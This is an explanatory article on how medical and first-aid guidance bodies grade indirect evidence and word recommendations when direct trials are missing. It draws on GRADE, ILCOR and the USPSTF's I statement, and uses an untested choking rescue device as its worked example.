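# How to issue and revise safety recommendations without direct evidence

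## What does it mean to give safety advice without direct evidence?

Safety guidance is advice that an organisation publishes to help others prevent or limit a harm. An organisation that issues such advice, such as a medical society or an accident investigation board, is a guidance body. In medicine, the modern practice dates from 1992, when the US Institute of Medicine defined guidelines as "systematically developed statements to assist practitioner and patient decisions". *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Woolf, Schünemann and colleagues, 2012) starts from that definition. Guidance bodies prefer to base their advice on measurements of what works, but they often have to issue it before anyone has made those measurements.

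Suppose a company starts selling a rescue device for bystanders, as several now do with suction masks for choking. No trial has compared it with the first aid that people already learn. Schools and parents ask the national first-aid body whether they should buy one, and the schools want an answer this term. The body has some laboratory results, reports from satisfied users and a general understanding of how the device should work. It can tell people to use the device, tell them not to, or publish nothing. If it recommends the device, it must also say when a bystander should stop the familiar manoeuvres and use it. Bodies that do this work return to such questions regularly. ILCOR (2026), the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, has evaluated evidence continuously since 2015, with a comprehensive update every five years.

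A precaution is a measure meant to reduce a harm. The device is an untested precaution because nobody has measured how using it affects that harm.

### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence comes from studies that compare the precaution with an alternative, in the people or systems concerned, and measure the outcome that matters. For the rescue device, such a study would compare how many people survive real emergencies when ordinary bystanders use the device and when they use the usual first aid. All other relevant evidence is indirect, including results from other populations, substitute outcomes, simulations and known mechanisms. *Clearing the airway?* (Haupt, Chionis and Wang, 2025) reports indirect evidence because surgeons tested a choking device on cadavers, whereas the question concerns ordinary bystanders helping living people.

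*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), part of the guidance for GRADE, the most widely used system for rating medical evidence, precisely distinguishes direct from indirect evidence. A panel first writes down its target question in four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Evidence is indirect to the extent that a study, as carried out, differs from the target on any of the four. The outcome often differs. For example, investigators measure whether an artery is open after a procedure because that is quicker than waiting to see who has a heart attack.

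Indirect evidence can be more trustworthy than direct evidence. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of heart valves for patients on dialysis. Mechanical valves require long-term anticoagulant drugs and tissue valves do not, so the reviewers wanted to know how much extra bleeding mechanical valves cause. The studies that compared the two valves directly were too weak to establish this. The reviewers turned to five randomised trials of the anticoagulant warfarin against placebo in other kinds of patient, where bleeding was about three times as frequent on warfarin (rate ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). They lowered their confidence in this evidence because the patients were different, but still trusted it more than the direct comparison.

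Evidence can also stop being direct. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid-19. Omicron then replaced the earlier variants, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it poorly. A World Health Organization panel recommended against the drugs, although no trial had tested them in patients infected with omicron.

A panel's claim that it found "no evidence" needs checking. Guyatt and colleagues observe that panels often mean only that they found no direct evidence. They cite a study of recommendations labelled as expert opinion, most of which turned out to rest on indirect evidence that nobody had identified as such.

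### Four situations behind "no evidence"

"There is no evidence that it works" can describe four situations, and they call for different advice.

- Nobody has studied the precaution. Most new devices start here, and the body's view should stay wherever the indirect evidence put it.
- People have studied it badly, with too few cases, no comparison group, or outcomes that only the pleased users reported. The results may lean one way, but a body cannot tell how much of the lean comes from the method.
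- The studies conflict. Woolf and colleagues give the example of mammography, where several randomised trials produced a large body of data and experts still disagreed for two decades, mostly about which trials to trust and how large the benefit was at different ages. More data of the same kind would not obviously have ended that dispute.
- Good studies looked for a useful effect, would probably have found one, and did not.

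Only in the last case does "no evidence that it works" come close to "evidence that it does not work".

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) is the standard warning against confusing the two. Its main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed for a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. Small trials like this were common. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials from 1978–9 with non-significant results, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

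The trial of 100 patients provided so little evidence because a non-significant result was about 95% likely whether or not a worthwhile difference existed. The trial had only a 5% chance of detecting such a difference, and the conventional test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when there is no difference. A reader who thought a difference 50% likely before the trial should therefore have thought the same afterwards. In a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the difference, a non-significant result is 10% likely if the difference is real and 95% likely if it is not, so the same reader should drop from 50% to a little under 10%.

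Failing to find an effect is evidence that it is absent if the search would probably have found it, and the more probable that was, the stronger the evidence. This applies to reports of harm as well as to trials. A lack of complaints about a device is some evidence that it is safe if hospitals must report injuries from it, but almost none if no one collects the reports. With enough data, it is proper to conclude that there is no meaningful effect. Burton, in a post for Cochrane UK's series on understanding evidence, says that reviewers reach this conclusion fairly often. Burton's reasoning is that when many patients have been studied and no difference detected, any remaining effect is too small to matter and further studies are unnecessary.

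When the evidence is inconclusive, a trial's confidence interval is a better guide than its verdict. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) describes a trial whose researchers concluded that removing children's adenoids does not prevent further ear infections. The confidence interval included an absolute risk reduction of 18%, which is less than the 25% the researchers had hoped to find, but many parents would still consider it worthwhile.

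### No harm so far: the rule of three

Safety questions often concern something with no record of harm. For example, the maker of a device may report 300 uses and no injuries, and we need to know how dangerous the device could still be.

Let p be the chance of injury in one use. If uses are independent, the chance of seeing no injury in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

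(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n.

If no harm occurs in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 uses without an injury, the bound is 1%. A device that injures one person in every hundred would still have about a one in twenty chance of causing no injuries in 300 uses. If a recommendation led to 50,000 uses a year, a 1% rate would mean 500 injuries.

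Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and urged surgeons to use it, because they were reporting zero deaths in their first series of keyhole operations. The approximation is meant for more than 30 patients, but with 20 it still gives 15%, close to the exact figure of 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%. They called it premature or even irresponsible to name such an operation the method of choice based on a single series.

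The bound assumes that somebody recorded every injury and that future users will resemble past ones, and neither is safe to assume of a maker's own figures. It is also a worst case, which makes it a poor basis for comparing risks. The bound is 10% for a device with 30 uses without injury, and 0.1% for an old manoeuvre with 3,000. A panel that compared the two would rate the device a hundred times as dangerous purely because it is new. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about such comparisons, and adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several bounds in one calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and recommends using everything already known about the risk and carrying the whole range of uncertainty through to the decision.

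### Why the direct test may be missing

Direct evidence is sometimes missing because a harm is so rare that studying it would take a very large number of people. If a harm affects one person in 1,000 and a precaution halves that risk, a study needs about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, by the standard sample-size formula. Few precautions attract enough funding for a study of that size.

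Emergencies are also hard to study, because nobody can predict who will need rescuing or stop to ask for consent. A trial may be unethical even where there are enough cases to run one. In *Use of simulation in the evaluation of airway clearance devices*, Hristonof, Amantéa and colleagues (2025) defend testing on mannequins because choking is acute and unpredictable, and patient safety rules out randomisation. They concede that a mannequin does not reliably reproduce a human airway. Other precautions could be tested but are too new to have been tested yet. A body issuing advice should know which obstacle it faces, because a new precaution can be tested in time, while rare events will remain hard to study.

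### Parachutes

Some precautions seem to need no trial. Smith and Pell (2003) made this case in a satirical systematic review, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*. They searched medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes in jumps from more than 100 metres and found none. They concluded that readers could either accept that common sense might apply in exceptional circumstances or forbid parachutes outside a properly conducted trial.

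Smith and Pell make a serious point within their joke. If everyone who fell without a parachute died, any survival with one would be evidence that parachutes work. People have survived enormous falls without one, but so rarely that the inference still holds. Falling from a great height without a parachute almost always kills, and does so at once, so the usual worries about untested measures carry little weight. Differences in health or income could not turn near-certain death into near-certain survival, though Smith and Pell jokingly suggest that parachute users may just be healthier and richer than people who jump without one.

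Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) calculated how many jumpers they would need for the satirical trial reported in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*. They assumed that a jump from 4,000 metres would kill or seriously injure 99% of people without a parachute, and that a parachute would reduce that risk by 95%. Fourteen jumpers would give them a 99% chance of detecting the effect. Testing the precaution that halves a one-in-1,000 harm took about 94,000 people, with a lower chance of detecting the effect.

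Yeh and colleagues ran a randomised trial of parachutes in which people jumped from parked aircraft, from an average height of 0.6 metres. They approached 92 people and randomised the 23 who were eligible and willing, most of them investigators on the study, to a parachute or an empty backpack. None of the parachutes opened and nobody was hurt in either group, so they reported that parachutes did not significantly reduce death or major injury. This is direct evidence about jumping from a parked aircraft, but extremely indirect evidence about skydiving. In The BMJ's *We jumped from planes without parachutes (and lived to tell the tale)* (2018), four of the investigators explain that when people already believe in a measure, those at real risk refuse to be randomised. The trial then fills up with people at low risk, and can mislead even if it is well run.

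The same four investigators also object to how doctors commonly use the parachute analogy. They think most modern treatments are unlikely to be nearly as effective as a parachute, and that randomisation remains critical for the vast majority. The first-aid body can check how well the analogy fits its device by asking what happens without it. A choking person may clear the object by coughing or after a few blows on the back. Recovery after using the device is therefore much weaker evidence that it works than a safe landing is for a parachute.

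### Two errors, and silence

When a precaution's benefit is less obvious than a parachute's, a body that recommends it before there is direct evidence may be recommending something useless or harmful. Smith and Pell give the example of hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies found less heart disease among women who took it, and doctors read this as a reason to prescribe it to healthy women, but randomised trials then showed that it raised the risk. A useless precaution that is harmless in itself can still delay help if a bystander spends the first minute of an emergency unpacking it.

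The body can also fail to recommend a precaution that works. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, after a heart attack. Only five reached statistical significance. Pooling all 24 trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, but doctors had taken a long time to recognise the drug's value because so many trials were apparently negative. This second error is harder to see because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived, whereas an injury from a recommended device can be traced to a person and a product.

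Caution can mean either acting or holding back. Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but they question whether absence of evidence justifies inaction when public health is at stake. Woolf and colleagues write that when the evidence is unclear, panels weigh factors including the harms of inaction, the harms of the intervention and the severity of the condition.

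A body that says nothing about the device is still making a choice. Instructors will go on teaching what they taught last year, which may never have been tested in a trial either, and families who already own the device will follow the seller's instructions on the box.

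## How do guidance bodies grade evidence when little of it is direct?

Once the first-aid body decides to answer the schools, it must judge how much to rely on cadaver tests, users' reports and some knowledge of anatomy. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a procedure for making that judgement. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, the group formed in 2000 to address the shortcomings of existing grading systems, and more than 120 organisations now endorse or use its method.

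According to the GRADE working group, a rating describes how certain it is that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. The panel chooses the threshold. It might ask whether the choking device saves any lives, or whether it saves at least 20 in every 1,000 people who choke. From the same studies, the panel could be fairly sure that the device saves some lives but quite unsure that it saves that many.

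In 2025, the BMJ published Core GRADE, seven papers that restate the essentials of GRADE. Guyatt, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Core GRADE is needed* that twenty years of separate papers had left the guidance poorly organised and partly out of date. The GRADE working group has also launched the GRADE Book as its official source, with what Cochrane calls major changes based on decision thresholds. The two versions share most but not all of their rules, so a guidance body should state which one it followed.

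### Questions and outcomes

The panel starts with the four-part question, which specifies the population, intervention, comparator and outcome. Small changes in wording can change which studies count. "Should bystanders use the device instead of back blows?" and "Should they use it once back blows have failed?" need different comparisons, and a study that answers one may be nearly useless for the other. ILCOR's template also includes the study design and time frame (Morley, Berg and colleagues, 2025, *2025 International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation Consensus on Science With Treatment Recommendations*).

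The panel then lists the outcomes and marks each one as critical or important before it searches for studies. It rates the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same studies may be sound on one outcome and weak on another. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, the overall rating is usually the lowest among the critical outcomes. If the first-aid body counts survival as critical and bystanders' confidence as important, excellent studies of confidence cannot raise a low overall rating.

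How a panel ranks outcomes therefore affects its overall rating of the evidence. Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, point out that two panels with the same studies can reach different overall ratings if only one considers a poorly studied outcome critical. ILCOR's task forces sometimes revisit their rankings after the search. This can be reasonable, but it also lets a panel demote outcomes that nobody has measured.

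### Rating down and rating up

Certainty has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Observational studies start at low because people who receive a treatment often differ from those who do not, and statistical adjustment cannot remove differences that nobody measured. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem residual confounding.

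A panel can then lower the rating for five reasons, usually by one level and sometimes by two.

- **Risk of bias.** Poor methods, such as a lack of blinding or missing outcome data, may have distorted the results. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, three sound trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day, while six weaker trials put it at 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the sound trials and did not rate down.
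- **Inconsistency.** The studies disagree by more than chance would explain. If a difference between kinds of patient credibly accounts for the disagreement, *Core GRADE 3* (2025) advises panels to rate each kind separately.
- **Indirectness.** The studies differ from the panel's question in a way that could change the size of the effect.
- **Imprecision.** The confidence interval is too wide to support a decision. ILCOR rated evidence from three trials with 9,272 adults as moderate for this reason. The trials compared giving drugs into bone with giving them into a vein during cardiac arrest, and the interval ran from 10 fewer survivors per 1,000 to 11 more.
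- **Publication bias.** Unfavourable studies may never have appeared. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those reached print. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Investigators left 22 of them unpublished and published 11 as if they were positive.

Guyatt and colleagues add that a set of small, industry-funded studies should raise suspicion of publication bias even when nobody has found an unpublished trial. Much of the early evidence on a new rescue device is likely to come from such studies.

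A panel can also raise the rating of observational evidence when the effect is large. It considers raising the rating by one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two if it changes the risk more than fivefold. Modelling studies suggest that unmeasured differences between groups rarely produce effects that big. A review of babies' sleeping positions found that the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which is enough to justify raising the rating by one level. The panel should raise the rating only if it has found no other serious fault in the studies.

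A dose-response gradient, in which more of the treatment brings more of the effect, can also raise the rating, but it can mislead. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer was more common the more coffee people drank. The real cause was smoking, and heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

The GRADE Working Group recognises one further reason to rate evidence up, which applies when the likely confounding would have made the effect look smaller. For example, if ambulance controllers send specialist teams to the sickest patients and those patients still survive more often than others, the teams' true effect is probably at least as large as the observed one. Core GRADE does not include this reason, but it keeps a related rule that a panel need not rate evidence down for a bias that would have pushed the result the other way.

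### An evidence profile, column by column

Panels set out these judgements in an evidence profile, a table with a row for each outcome. Morley and colleagues publish one for prehospital critical care, in which specialist teams treat people whose hearts have stopped outside hospital. It compares this care with advanced life support, the usual ambulance care. Its single row covers survival to hospital admission or the return of a heartbeat, in patients whose arrest did not follow an injury.

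| Column | Entry | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Studies and design | 8 non-randomised studies | Gives the amount of evidence and its type |
| Risk of bias | Serious | Lowers the rating by one level |
| Inconsistency | Not serious | Leaves the rating unchanged |
| Indirectness | Not serious | Leaves the rating unchanged |
| Imprecision | Serious | Lowers the rating by one level |
| Other considerations | None | Records publication bias and any reason to rate up |
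| Patients | 6,035 of 31,337 (19.3%) with critical care; 50,789 of 608,423 (8.3%) with usual care | Gives the raw counts |
| Relative effect | Odds ratio 1.95 (1.35 to 2.82) | Pools the studies' comparisons |
| Absolute effect | 67 more per 1,000 (26 to 121 more) | Converts the ratio into people |
| Certainty | Low | Gives the rating for this outcome |
| Importance | Critical | Makes this row count towards the overall rating |

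The raw percentages differ by 11 points, or 110 people per 1,000, but the absolute effect is only 67 per 1,000 because it is calculated by applying the odds ratio to the survival rate under usual care. That rate is 8.3%, which corresponds to odds of about 0.0905. Multiplying by 1.95 gives odds of about 0.176, or a survival rate of 15.0%, which is 67 more survivors per 1,000. The raw totals mix patients from different studies, where survival may differ for reasons unrelated to the teams. The pooled ratio compares patients within each study, so it is the better guide.

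ILCOR must have started this evidence at high, because it lost two levels and finished at low. If it had started at low, it would have finished at very low. ILCOR judges non-randomised studies with a tool called ROBINS-I, which counts residual confounding as part of the risk of bias. Starting the evidence at low as well would penalise the studies twice for confounding.

Guyatt and colleagues say that both routes should lead to the same final rating, but here they might not. A panel following Core GRADE would start the rating at low and drop it to very low if it judged the imprecision serious. That judgment would depend on the threshold the panel chose. The interval runs from 26 to 121 more survivors, which is precise enough to support some benefit but not to show a benefit of at least 50 more survivors.

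The odds ratio of 1.95 also falls just short of the usual threshold for a large effect, but a slightly higher figure would not have raised the rating, because the studies had already been marked down for bias. The "not serious" entry under indirectness applies to whether patients reach hospital alive. Some of those patients die there, so for a panel that wanted to know how many go home, this outcome would be a substitute, and the entry would probably change.

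### Four kinds of indirectness

Evidence can fail to match the question in any of its four parts. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt and colleagues also estimate how likely each kind of mismatch is to justify a lower rating.

| Part of the question | Possible mismatch for the choking device | Likelihood of rating down |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Cadavers instead of living people | Low in general, because relative effects are usually similar across patients |
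| Intervention | Surgeons use it instead of untrained bystanders | Intermediate |
| Comparison | Investigators compare it with no treatment instead of back blows | Substantial when an effective alternative exists |
| Outcome | Object removed instead of life saved | High |

The low figure for population applies to studies of living patients, so it offers little reassurance to anyone relying on cadavers. In a more typical case, a panel on pancreatitis in children found very little evidence on antibiotics at that age, so it used studies of adults.

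The absolute effect may differ in a new population even when the relative effect is the same. If only 2% of patients survived under usual care, an odds ratio of 1.95 would mean 18 more survivors per 1,000 instead of 67. Andrews and colleagues note that a panel can be confident of this baseline risk in one setting and unsure of it in another, which is a reason to rate the evidence down for indirectness.

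A trial of bowel cancer screening illustrates indirectness of the intervention. Investigators in Norway, Poland and Sweden assigned more than 84,000 people to be invited for a colonoscopy or not, and in Poland only 33% of those invited took part. Invitations reduced bowel cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. This result is direct evidence for a health ministry deciding whether to send invitations, but indirect evidence for a person deciding whether to have the test. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated a 45% reduction for those who attended, or about 6 cases per 1,000, though with a greater risk of bias.

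Devices create a further problem because manufacturers keep changing them. Early glucose monitors for diabetes lasted a few days, while later ones last for weeks or months and can control an insulin pump. Guideline panels have had to choose between excluding studies of obsolete monitors and including them but rating their evidence as less certain.

Indirectness in the comparison can make a new product look better than it is. Makers of newer antipsychotic drugs ran eight trials against a fixed dose of 20 mg of haloperidol a day, well above the recommended amount, which exaggerated the new drugs' advantage in side effects. Sometimes nobody has compared two treatments with each other, only each of them with a third. Analysts can then estimate the missing comparison with a network meta-analysis, provided that the patients in the different trials are alike in whatever affects the outcome. Core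 GRADE does not cover these analyses.

Substitute outcomes are the type of indirect evidence most likely to lower a rating, because treatments that improve a measurement often don't improve patients' lives. Six trials with 458 patients compared two ways of widening a narrowed heart valve. Patients mainly care about breathlessness and other symptoms of heart failure, but no trial followed these over the long term. The investigators measured the valve's area instead. The reviewers inferred that symptoms would differ little or not at all between the two methods, and rated the evidence very low because of indirectness, imprecision and inconsistency.

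How far a study's rating drops depends on how closely the substitute outcome tracks the real one. If the real outcome is fractures in patients with kidney failure, Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating of a study of blood calcium and phosphate by two levels, but that of a study of bone density by perhaps only one.

Evidence of harm often transfers better between diseases than evidence of benefit. A steroid that helps in one disease may do nothing in another, but its side effects will probably be similar in both. A panel may therefore rate the evidence down by only one level, or not at all, when the harms were seen in other patients.

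### Mechanisms and simulations

When the question is about children but all the studies are of adults, a panel has no data to test whether the effect differs, so it has to reason from biology or from similar conditions. Guyatt and colleagues call this mechanistic reasoning and consider it less secure than evidence from the patients concerned. Such reasoning therefore affects a GRADE rating mainly through the judgement of indirectness.

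Guidance bodies treat simulations as studies whose population and outcome differ from those in the question under review. ILCOR's reviewers sometimes extend their searches to animal and manikin studies when there is little other evidence. A randomised trial on manikins may have no methodological faults and still provide weak evidence about survival, because it includes no choking patients.

Woolf and colleagues recommend drawing the reasoning as a chain and looking for evidence on each link. For the choking device, a bystander must fit the mask, the mask must seal, the suction must move the object, and the person must then recover. If each of these four links independently had an 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would have a 41% chance. A panel should avoid claiming support from randomised trials when they cover only one link.

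Some philosophers think evidence of mechanisms should have a more formal role. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a cause normally requires both evidence that it makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism connecting the two. Others in this tradition want reviewers to search for mechanistic studies and rate them alongside trials.

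They argue this partly because statistics alone can mislead, as happened with coffee. They also point out that applying a trial's results to new patients requires assuming that the treatment works the same way in them. GRADE panels already make such assumptions, so it seems odd not to rate the evidence for them. The laboratory tests that turned the World Health Organization panel against the covid-19 antibodies were evidence of this kind.

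The usual reply is a list of mechanisms that seemed convincing but failed. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients on two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, died more than twice as often as patients on placebo. Doctors also used to recommend putting babies to sleep on their fronts, partly because they feared that babies on their backs would choke on vomit. Guyatt and colleagues give the more recent example of hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin for covid-19, which drew more enthusiasm than indirect evidence could support.

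These failures are good reasons to distrust mechanisms, but weaker reasons to leave them unrated. A careful reviewer of the heart drugs could have noticed the lack of evidence that suppressing extra beats prolonged life, but would have found it harder to foresee that the drugs would kill people in some other way. A mechanism shows that a treatment helps only if every link holds and no unknown effect cancels the benefit, whereas one broken link is usually enough to show that the treatment will not help. Laboratory evidence was therefore a safer basis for abandoning the antibodies than it would have been for adopting them.

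### Expert evidence and expert opinion

Panels also draw on people with experience of the problem. Expert evidence is what these people have observed, while expert opinion is what they conclude. For example, a paramedic may report seeing bystanders use the device six times, with the object coming out in four cases. That report is evidence, but the same paramedic's view that every school should own one is opinion.

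The distinction matters because a panel can check and combine observations. Before any discussion, it can ask every expert how many cases they saw, what happened in each and which other measures people tried. It should also ask about failures, which are easier to forget. Two experts who disagree about the device may have seen similar results, or may be describing the same incident.

Pooled observations of this kind amount to an unpublished case series, so the rules for case series should apply. Guyatt and colleagues initially rate the certainty of evidence from case series as low, and almost always reduce it to very low because case series have no comparison group. They still think a panel is better off using very low certainty evidence than deciding without any evidence.

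Harms that only the treatment can cause are an exception. A study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy found 1.64 cases of bleeding and 0.85 perforations per 1,000 within 30 days. Both are so rare in people who have not had the procedure that a comparison group would have added little. Well-kept records of injuries from a suction mask could be similarly informative, but experts' memories of such injuries would be too incomplete.

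### From evidence to a decision

A body's advice should depend on more than the certainty of the evidence. GRADE panels record their judgement on each criterion, and the evidence behind it, in a table called an evidence-to-decision framework. ILCOR's criteria are the priority of the problem, benefits and harms, certainty of the evidence, resources, equity, cost-benefit, acceptability and feasibility. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) treats costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity as secondary considerations that matter most when the decision concerns a whole population.

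To weigh benefits against harms, a panel has to judge how much people value each outcome. Andrews and colleagues describe a panel of chest physicians who assumed that preventing one stroke was worth causing three serious stomach or bowel bleeds. Suppose a drug prevents 5 strokes per 1,000 patients and causes 10 such bleeds. Under the panel's assumption, preventing 5 strokes is worth causing 15 bleeds, so the drug does more good than harm. If a stroke were only as bad as one bleed, the drug would do more harm than good. Panels rarely have good studies of what patients prefer, but if they state the ratio they assumed, readers can at least substitute their own.

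For the choking device, the framework would add questions that no cadaver study covers: whether poorer schools could afford it, whether staff could find it within seconds, and whether buying it would displace first-aid training. The answers will vary by place. Andrews and colleagues quote the advice to "globalize the evidence, localize the decisions". ILCOR likewise accepts that an intervention may be too expensive or complex for a universal recommendation. Given the same evidence profile, a city whose ambulances already carry specialist doctors could reasonably adopt prehospital critical care, while a rural district could spend its money on more ambulances.

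## What can a body say when the evidence does not settle the question?

After a panel rates its evidence, it still has to decide what to say. If the first-aid body rates the evidence on the choking device as very low, it could tell every school to buy one, suggest that some schools consider it, or say that it cannot judge, and schools would act differently on each answer.

### Five forms of advice

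Guidance bodies can choose from five main forms of advice. The wording below for strong and weak recommendations comes from ILCOR, and the wording for the insufficient-evidence statement comes from the US Preventive Services Task Force.

| Form | Typical wording | When a body can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendation | "We recommend" | The panel is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms for nearly everyone, which normally takes high or moderate certainty |
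| Weak recommendation | "We suggest" | The benefits probably outweigh the harms, but the balance is uncertain or depends on people's values and resources |
| Good practice statement | A plain instruction with no rating | People need the message, they can act on it, and indirect evidence makes the net benefit clear |
| Insufficient-evidence statement | "The current evidence is insufficient to assess the balance of benefits and harms" | Evidence is lacking, poor or conflicting, and the panel cannot tell which way the balance lies |
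| Research-only recommendation | "Use only in research" | The evidence does not support general use, but a study could settle the matter at a reasonable cost |

Strong and weak recommendations can also be negative, as in "we recommend against".

A strong recommendation means that nearly everyone should act. Alexander (2015) sums up the message as "just do it" in *Clinical practice and public health guidelines*, a doctoral thesis on the World Health Organization (WHO). A health ministry that receives a strong recommendation can adopt the measure without reconsidering whether it should.

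A weak recommendation leaves room for different choices. Morley and colleagues list three types of weak recommendation that ILCOR uses. A conditional recommendation depends on patients' values, the setting or the available resources. A discretionary recommendation depends on the opinion of the patient or practitioner. A qualified recommendation comes with an explanation of what would lead to a different decision. ILCOR prints the certainty of the evidence beside every recommendation, strong or weak.

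Good practice statements carry no rating because the panel has not formally reviewed the evidence behind them. Alexander's example is the advice to triage people with symptoms of tuberculosis, that is, to separate them promptly from other patients and test them. No study has compared triage with no triage, but there is good evidence that symptoms identify the people likely to have the disease and that isolating them reduces its spread. Collecting all of that evidence would be a poor use of a panel's time. A panel can quickly check whether a statement qualifies by asking whether anyone would seriously recommend the opposite. "Call an ambulance if the object does not come out" passes because no one would seriously advise against it, but someone could seriously advise against "keep a suction device in every school".

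A research-only recommendation restricts what people do now, unlike the usual call for more research at the end of a guideline. GRADE guidance reserves it for measures that lack the evidence for a recommendation, when further research could greatly reduce the uncertainty and would be worth its cost. The first-aid body might advise ambulance services to carry the device only within a study that records every use, including the failures. This would slow the spread of an untested product while producing the missing evidence. But if no study is open to the people asking, a research-only recommendation amounts to advice against the measure. A single school could hardly run its own study, since it might not see a serious choking case for years.

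### The I statement and its reform

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is an independent panel that advises American primary care clinicians on screening and other preventive services for people without symptoms. It grades each service by the size of its net benefit and how certain the panel is of that size. When certainty is high, a substantial benefit gets an A, a moderate benefit a B and a small benefit a C. A service with no net benefit, or a net harm, gets a D. The grades are the same when certainty is moderate, except that a substantial benefit gets a B. The panel advises clinicians to offer A and B services, offer C services to selected patients, and discourage D services.

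The Task Force always issues an insufficient-evidence statement, or I statement, when certainty is low, however large a service's benefit appears to be. It adds that if clinicians offer the service anyway, patients should understand the uncertainty.

I statements are common. In 2008 the Task Force had them for screening adults for glaucoma, older adults for dementia and men for prostate cancer, among others. It had earlier called such a statement an "I recommendation", which said the evidence was "insufficient to recommend for or against" routinely providing a service. Clinicians pointed out that this wording recommended nothing. Some called it "useless" or "worse than useless", and in focus groups they asked what they should do with individual patients.

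*Update on the Methods of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force* (Petitti, Teutsch and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Task Force responded. At a workshop in spring 2005, it renamed the I recommendation an I statement. It also considered whether to "nuance the I" by adding a suggestion for or against the service, but decided not to because such suggestions would have led clinicians to offer services routinely without even moderate certainty of a net benefit. This conflicted with the Task Force's principle of avoiding overall harm.

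The Task Force chose instead to give clinicians information with which to make their own decisions. It falls under four headings, which Petitti and colleagues call domains:

- potential preventable burden, meaning the death, disability and suffering that the condition causes
- potential harms of the service, from anxiety after a false alarm to death from a follow-up procedure
- costs, including the time that clinicians and patients could have spent on something else
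- current practice, meaning how widely clinicians already provide the service

Petitti and colleagues apply the domains to CT screening for lung cancer, which had an I statement at the time. The burden was large, at about 160,000 American deaths a year, but scans found suspicious lesions in about 13% of people at risk, and only about 10% of the lesions found on a first scan were cancer. Screening 1,000 people would therefore find suspicious lesions in about 130, of whom about 13 would have cancer. The other 117 would face more tests and, in some cases, chest surgery. A clinician might reasonably decide not to screen. Checking adolescents' blood pressure also had an I statement, but it takes a few minutes and most clinicians already did it, so a clinician might reasonably continue.

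An I statement does not predict how later studies will turn out. The Task Force had issued I statements on both CT scans for lung cancer and vitamin E supplements for preventing cancer and heart disease. In 2013 it recommended the scans for people who had smoked heavily, after a large trial found that they reduced deaths from lung cancer. In 2014 it recommended against the supplements.

The reform leaves clinicians to do the hardest step, which is combining the four domains into an overall view. Current practice is also an odd consideration, since it favours whatever clinicians already do. Petitti and colleagues defend including it because clinicians fear lawsuits if they omit a common service, patients expect such services, and habits are hard to change. These pressures are real, but they don't affect whether a service works.

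The Task Force also considered adopting GRADE and declined. Petitti and colleagues write that GRADE leads to a recommendation on every topic and has no equivalent of the I statement. They suggest the two approaches differ because a sick patient needs some decision about treatment, whereas a healthy person loses little if a clinician does not offer an unproven test. The choking device raises both kinds of question, since a school can put off buying one, but a bystander who has one beside a choking child must decide then whether to use it.

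### Why ILCOR changed its policy

ILCOR's task forces used to face the same complaint because, when they could not make even a weak recommendation, they often wrote that there was "insufficient evidence" to advise or that any recommendation would be too speculative. Morley and colleagues explain that making no recommendation seemed the most transparent option when the evidence favored neither side. They now think it is sometimes unhelpful for international experts to give no guidance.

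ILCOR now issues good practice statements in some of these cases. Each statement must be necessary, clear and actionable, have a rationale based on indirect evidence, and bring a benefit if people follow it. ILCOR's task forces have begun to complete an evidence-to-decision framework for each one, as the GRADE Working Group advises. They have also revisited old recommendations, many from 2010 or earlier, that did not rest on systematic reviews. When they found no direct evidence, they sometimes withdrew the recommendation or converted it into a good practice statement.

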